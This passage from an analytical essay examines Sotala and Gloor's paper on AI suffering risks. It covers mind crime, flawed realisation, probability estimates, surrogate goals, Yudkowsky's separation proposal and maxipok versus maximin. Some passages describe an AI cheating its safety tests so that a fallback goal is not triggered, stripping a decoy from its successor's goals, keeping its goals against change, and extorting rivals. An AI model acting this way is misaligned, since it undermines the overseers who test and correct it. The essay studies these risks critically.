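Tomasik's view makes suffering subroutines more likely, but it weakens the case that they are an s-risk in Sotala and Gloor's sense, which requires severe suffering. It also makes a good singleton less effective as a cure. Tomasik thinks a utopia of simulated humans might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because brains are complicated and contain fairly intelligent processes. Eliminating the simplest kinds of suffering might require giving up computation altogether. On Metzinger's view, the victims would suffer in a more familiar sense,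 but a careful designer could avoid creating them.

Metzinger doesn't think anyone should rely on such care yet. In *Artificial Suffering*, he proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He describes the evolution of animals as a first explosion of suffering and wants to prevent a second one in machines. He thinks the risk can't be calculated because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and that it is wrong to take incalculable risks of this size. Better knowledge could justify ending the ban early or extending it. He acknowledges that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

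*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument is unsound and rests on a category error. It describes him as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering, but he writes that machine suffering could be very unlike ours and treats the explosion as a risk to investigate. Still, his proposal does little to support a high probability, because a risk that nobody can calculate might be large or very small.

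### Mind crime

Mind crime is Bostrom's term for harm to conscious minds that an AI simulates. The AI would usually run these simulations to get information. To study human psychology, it might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent civilisations arise and whether it should expect to meet one. If the simulated animals were conscious, the simulation would repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

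An indifferent AI would have little reason to spare the minds it simulates. DiGiovanni notes that removing their suffering could make the simulation less accurate or take extra effort. But a superintelligence might learn what it needs from much cruder models that contain no minds. The danger therefore depends on how much detail is useful and on what a process needs to be conscious.

Sotala and Gloor again list concern only for humans and general indifference as design errors that could cause such suffering. They add that an AI in conflict with someone who cares about suffering might create suffering minds to extort them. Extortion requires a rival, so it is unlikely under a singleton unless the singleton meets another civilisation. DiGiovanni observes that carrying out such threats would leave every party worse off, which gives AIs a reason to reach an agreement, but notes that humans go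 to war despite the same incentive.

The other error is to give everyone alive their own planet or galaxy, with no rules about what they do there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some owners used their territory for cruelty. If one person in a million did so, a population of eight billion would produce 8,000 such territories. The AI would again be following its instructions. Adding a single rule to them against creating suffering minds might prevent the problem.

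### Flawed realization

In a flawed realization, the AI's goals closely match human values but contain a mistake that ruins the result. Such an AI might want to fill the universe with minds living worthwhile lives. If it is wrong about what makes a life worthwhile, the mistake affects every mind it creates. An AI with completely alien goals may create minds only when they are useful, so Sotala and Gloor think a slightly flawed version of a utopian goal could lead to more suffering than a completely different goal.

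Sotala and Gloor worry especially about AI systems that learn their values from people. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A system that gave too much weight to past values, or predicted future ones badly, might make similar judgements on a vast scale. It might also adopt the common human wish to see wrongdoers suffer.

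The Victorian example shows that people can accept severe pain for reasons that later seem absurd. But they can also change their minds, so a system that correctly predicted what people would value after reflection might avoid this mistake. Flawed realization would cause an s-risk only if the flaw made lives terrible and the AI still had the goal of creating them. Sotala and Gloor do not estimate how many mistakes would meet both conditions.

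### How probable these outcomes are

Sotala and Gloor write in their abstract that s-risks are comparable to extinction in probability, but in the body of the paper they argue only that s-risks have a reasonable probability. Most of their arguments show that some kind of suffering could happen, which is much weaker than showing that it is about as likely as extinction.

Althaus and Gloor argue more directly, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that the chance of at least one scenario happening may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. They warn that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent.

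But these scenarios are not independent, since most of them require computers to be capable of suffering. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they are, and each scenario has a 10 percent chance if so. Each still has a 2 percent chance overall, but if they are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one of the ten falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 13 percent. Adding more such scenarios can never raise it above 20 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real ones could be much lower. Counting many scenarios also raises the estimated probability of extinction, which could happen in many ways.

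Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that there might be happy subroutines as well as suffering ones. They expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, though they reject the estimate some effective altruists gave them that the ratio will be a million to one. If they are right, suffering is less likely to exceed happiness, but not necessarily less likely to be astronomical in scale.

In 2023, DiGiovanni wrote that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He points to the lack of direct evidence for them and to the fact that most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue goals other than increasing suffering. This doesn't strictly contradict Althaus and Gloor, because the worst s-risks are only a small part of the category, and milder ones could still be about as likely as extinction. But Sotala and Gloor don't make this distinction in their abstract, and their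 paper doesn't justify the comparison with extinction for s-risks in general.

More recent research has estimated how likely some of the premises are. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and other academics, along with seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were 90 percent that such minds are possible, 73 percent that anyone will ever create one, 20 percent that someone will do so by 2030, and 65 percent by 2100.

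When estimating what would follow the first digital mind, participants had to assume that it would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimate was that within ten years, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans. They also rated the expected balance of welfare after ten years from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20 percent of those who answered expected a negative balance. Optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy and that happy ones might work better. Pessimists mentioned neglect, exploitation and painful training.

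The survey makes it harder to dismiss digital minds as science fiction, though Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider them likely or important were probably overrepresented. It does not estimate the probability of an s-risk. Mild boredom alone could make the balance negative, and a positive balance could still include a great deal of suffering. If 1 percent of a trillion human-like minds were in agony, that would be ten billion victims, more than the number of people alive today.

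People could also cause such suffering without a superintelligence. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, warns that if society wrongly dismissed AI systems as incapable of feeling, billions or trillions of them could suffer. This resembles Sotala and Gloor's indifference pathway, except that ordinary companies and their customers would be indifferent, rather than a superintelligence.

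In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) combined forecasts of demand for products such as virtual friends and AI workers with forecasts of the available computing power. He concluded that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the median case, the most numerous would be consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and computer game characters.

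Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. So his figures can't be combined with the survey's to predict how many minds will suffer. Many of his digital minds would be inactive most of the time. For example, he assumes that a virtual friend would run for six hours a week. Even his optimistic projection of computing power gives only about 280 billion digital minds in 2050. The example of a civilisation around a single star has 10^15 suffering minds, about 3,500 times as many. But his forecast ends in 2050, and Sotala and Gloor are mainly concerned with what might happen after civilisation spreads into space.

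## What the paper recommends and whether it would help

The remaining condition is that work done today can make vast suffering less likely or less severe. Sotala and Gloor suggest aligning AI with human values, building safeguards in case alignment fails, keeping AI designs far from ones that would cause suffering, researching suffering itself, and reconsidering two rules for decisions about humanity's future. They cover all this in about a page and a half, so most of the detailed argument comes from other work, some of it by Gloor.

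### General alignment work

Sotala and Gloor expect an AI with human values to avoid creating vast suffering and to stop others from creating it, since most people don't want it. They also favour political measures that alignment researchers were already recommending. In a turbulent world, governments might break agreements or rush through bad regulation, and developers in an arms race might neglect safety.

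DiGiovanni objects that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. An AI could share ordinary human values and still harm digital minds, because many humans might not care about them. It might spread life through space without doing much about the suffering in it. A ruler could also use an obedient AI to carry out cruel plans. But developers might prevent some of the worst outcomes without fully aligning an AI, for example by making it less inclined to start destructive conflicts.

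Alignment work could even make things worse by producing near misses, in which the AI ends up with a goal close to the intended one. Most goals an AI might have don't involve suffering. An AI trained to prevent suffering has to take it into account, so a small error might lead it to create suffering instead.

Suppose that without further research there is a 60 percent chance of complete failure, a 10 percent chance of a near miss and a 30 percent chance of success, and that research changes these chances to 45, 15 and 40 percent. Suppose also that complete failure causes 1 unit of suffering and success causes none. If a near miss is twice as bad as a complete failure, the research reduces expected suffering from 0.8 to 0.75. If it is ten times as bad, expected suffering rises from 1.6 to 1.95. With these invented probabilities, the research does harm whenever a near miss is more than three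 times as bad as a complete failure.

In 2018, Gloor thought that most near misses would probably involve no more suffering than a complete failure, but that a few could be exceptionally bad. By 2023, he considered the net effect of alignment work on s-risks unclear, whereas he and Sotala had written in their paper that alignment research seemed likely to reduce s-risks. One difficulty in judging this effect is that AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped helping.

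Gloor proposed combining alignment work with measures aimed directly at s-risks. He expected alignment to affect s-risks less than the best targeted measures would, because its effect is indirect and could either raise or lower these risks. Combining them could then make both extinction and vast suffering less likely. This answers the objection only if effective targeted measures exist and enough people work on them.

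Alignment might also harm the AI itself. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a brain emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers adjust her over the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, and for part of that time her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. They then secretly place her in virtual environments to test whether she is safe. If Emma has moral interests, standard safety techniques such as confinement, surveillance and altering her goals may seriously wrong her.

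Bradley and Saad think the same problem could arise with successors of today's language models. They want developers to delay creating such minds until someone has worked out how to align them ethically, which they don't claim is impossible. Mistreating one Emma would not be an s-risk, but emulations would be easy to copy, so a company could repeat the mistreatment on an enormous scale.

### Fallback goals and threats

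Sotala and Gloor think it is much easier to give an AI goals that avoid vast suffering than goals that capture everything people value. They therefore recommend fail-safe methods, which would keep the outcome tolerable if alignment failed. An AI might have the task of giving people more time to solve alignment properly. Or it might have a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests.

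The tests would be hard to design, partly because people with different values would have to agree on them. If the tests are too strict, the AI might abandon a good future over a minor fault, and if they are too lenient, it might keep pursuing a disastrous goal. A capable AI would also have a reason to cheat, since failing the tests would trigger the fallback and stop it from achieving its main goal.

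Sotala and Gloor warn that giving an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering could be dangerous if there are several superintelligences. A rival could create huge numbers of suffering minds to force the AI to do what the rival wanted. This threat would not work on an AI that cared only about paperclips.

Caspar Oesterheld had already proposed a possible solution at their own institute, in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann later named it a surrogate goal. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives an example in which Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she pays him. Suppose Alice had earlier made herself care more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across than about her own survival. Bob would then threaten to make the sphere instead.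 Alice might still pay, but if she refused, the sphere would do no harm. Similarly, a rival might threaten an AI that had such a goal by offering to make spheres rather than suffering minds.

For this to work, Bob must believe that Alice's goals have really changed. The new threat must also be about as attractive to him as the old one. If making the sphere is too expensive, he may go back to threatening her life, but if it is too cheap, he may threaten her more often. He could also make both threats at once. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

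Researchers have tried to build surrogate goals into agents based on language models. They wanted an agent to treat a threat to burn money the same way as a threat to spend money on hurting the person it represented. Further training, or extra software around the model, achieved this more precisely than written instructions alone. These results are encouraging about whether agents can be given surrogate goals, but they don't show that a real extortionist would switch to threatening to burn money.

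Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni describes another in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Suppose two AIs each commit to demanding 60 percent of a resource before seeing what the other has done. They can't both have 60 percent, so they may go to war. If they have agreed to simulate the war instead and accept the result, they avoid the destruction. The simulation would have to be crude enough not to contain conscious soldiers, or it could cause the suffering it was meant to avoid.

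The AIs don't need to agree on what a fair division would be, which is a considerable advantage. But each side may demand more if failed negotiations become less harmful, and the two sides might insist on different safe improvements. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, but worries that careless early decisions could prevent this. For example, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval and a war then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

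### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

Sotala and Gloor take their next recommendation from *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of an AI causing something worse than quickly killing everyone. Yudkowsky wants AI designs to be very different from any that would do this, so that a simple error could not turn one into the other.

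Suppose an AI scores a flourishing world +100, an empty world 0 and a world of mass suffering −100. If an error reverses the signs, mass suffering scores +100 and becomes the AI's goal. Now suppose an AI with a narrow task scores producing a vaccine +1 and everything else 0. If the sign is reversed, it will try not to produce the vaccine. It might do a great deal of damage in the process, but it would have no reason to seek mass suffering, which would score no higher than any other outcome without the vaccine.

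A reversal of this kind has already happened on a small scale. DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks describes a 2019 case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce as many of them as possible. The stakes were low, and a bad text generator is easy to switch off, but the case shows that competent developers can accidentally reward what they want to prevent.

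Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals, such as a particular piece of paper that it would consider worse than anything else. An AI with reversed goals would then fill the universe with paper. He rejects this because the AI would realise that the decoy was the only reason anyone might create the paper, and would remove the decoy from its successor's goals. Baumann, who proposes a similar idea called surrogate goals, thinks this obstacle can be overcome, for instance if the AI also cares about keeping its modified goals, but he acknowledges that it isn't clear how to make an AI care about this.

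Yudkowsky would prefer that early AI systems never represent complete human values. They could carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects that their operators had not approved. People training them could label both death and fates worse than death simply as "bad". This would also make extortion harder, because the AI would lack the information to identify the worst threat.

But an AI that considered death and endless torture equally bad would have no reason to choose death if those were the only options. Nor could it be the compassionate singleton that Sotala and Gloor hope might prevent suffering everywhere, though a later AI might be, since Yudkowsky's advice is for early systems. The separation may be hard to achieve with language models, which learn from human writing that describes suffering in detail. It also protects mainly against an AI that aims to cause suffering, whereas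 suffering subroutines and conscious simulations could arise as side effects of almost any goal.

### Research on suffering

Sotala and Gloor recommend research on the biological and computational basis of suffering, because it could show how likely suffering subroutines are and how to avoid them. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", moving from pleasant states to even more pleasant ones without suffering. The simulations that Agarwal and Edelman cite suggest such minds might be less motivated, but a designer might accept a less efficient worker if it could not suffer.

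They also want research on how vast suffering might come about, including work on extortion in economics, game theory and decision theory. Their institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, has concentrated on this question. Its two main programmes study harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them, not what makes a system capable of suffering.

In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk studied how language models acquire malicious personas, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Its staff contributed to the original paper on how training a model on examples of narrow misbehaviour can make it malicious much more generally. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model learns from such examples. In unpublished research, they investigated whether AI systems become spiteful when trained on games in which one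 player's gain is another's loss. Others at the centre began drafting proposals to persuade AI companies to make the use of safe Pareto improvements more likely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed its work on personas to malevolent ones in 2026. It held a workshop on safe Pareto improvements in February, published a research agenda in April and began testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out such improvements. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress on that agenda as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". The centre was seeking only $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, and its executive director and research director both left those posts in 2025. So Sotala and Gloor's complaint that few people study s-risks still holds to some extent.

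This research has made the recommendations more concrete. Researchers can now test a model for spite or for reckless commitments, which was hardly possible in 2017. They still have to show that changing today's models will affect the much more powerful systems that might cause an s-risk.

### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor warn against applying the rule as if extinction were the only such catastrophe, though they don't reject it as written.

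Another problem with maxipok is that it treats all existential catastrophes alike. Suppose one policy has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, another has a 1 percent chance of leaving everyone in agony, and both otherwise lead to good futures. Maxipok favours the second policy because it has a 99 percent chance of an OK outcome. But someone who thinks losing a good future to universal agony is more than twice as bad as losing it to extinction should choose the first. Maxipok also ignores s-risks that leave humanity's potential intact.

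In the 2018 Futures article on space colonisation, Torres used suffering risks to reassess maxipok. People often recommend settling space to help humanity survive disasters on Earth. Torres argued that settlers would develop into very different species and civilisations, too far apart for any common authority to keep the peace, and that catastrophic wars would be likely. Torres therefore recommended delaying colonisation for as long as possible. This recommendation depends on a pessimistic view of how distant civilisations would behave, but it applies Sotala and Gloor's general warning to a specific policy.

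Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises maxipok without relying on s-risks. It describes a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero but make the future permanently 5 percent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice. The same reasoning applies to lasting suffering that is too limited to count as an existential catastrophe.

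Sotala and Gloor are surprisingly sympathetic to another rule, maximin, under which one chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejected it because he took the worst case to be extinction, which might be imminent whatever people do. Maximin would then favour partying before the end. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, and that maximin correctly favours actions that avoid them. They suggest that maximin might not differ much from maxipok.

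Sotala and Gloor's reply to Bostrom is right, but following maximin strictly would be disastrous. Suppose humanity can choose between certain, painless extinction and a future that has a one-in-a-million chance of being hell and will otherwise be a utopia. The worst case is extinction in the first option and hell in the second, so maximin requires choosing extinction. Maxipok requires choosing the second option because it is almost sure to turn out well. Choosing extinction would also conflict with their proposal that people with different values cooperate.

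Maximin doesn't even support most efforts to reduce s-risks. If a policy cuts the chance of hell from 10 percent to 1 percent, the worst case is still hell, so under maximin the policy is no better than doing nothing. Sotala and Gloor defend maximin by saying that outcomes worse than extinction contribute significantly to the expected value of AI. But this is a reason to weigh outcomes by both severity and probability, and maximin ignores probability.

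### Whether anyone can affect events so distant

Gloor himself raised a more basic doubt in 2023. Preventing an s-risk requires predicting both how powerful AI will arrive and what will happen in the world it creates. He thought this went so far beyond what forecasting research has tested that there were only very fragile reasons to expect success. He also acknowledged that he and his colleagues had started from an outcome they considered terrible and then looked for ways it might happen, which could bias them toward exaggerating its likelihood. This approach also gave them no assurance that they could do anything about the outcome.

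His answer was to focus on the goals of the AI agents that might shape the future. An agent tends to pursue its goals in many circumstances, so people who influence those goals may not need to predict the circumstances in detail. DiGiovanni makes a similar argument. An AI judges its plans by its current goals, so it has a reason to keep those goals and pass them on to its successors. If such an AI gained lasting control, its goals could shape events for a very long time.

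Gloor's suggestions include keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes, preventing malevolent motives and training early systems not to think about distant superintelligences that might threaten them. These measures are probably the best available reply to the forecasting problem, but they require developers to know which goals are dangerous and to control which goals an AI learns. Choosing goals can be hard, because concern for suffering might prevent an s-risk or, in a near miss, help to cause one. In 2023, Gloor thought it might be too early to design specific safeguards, and he asked alignment researchers to watch for when this became possible.
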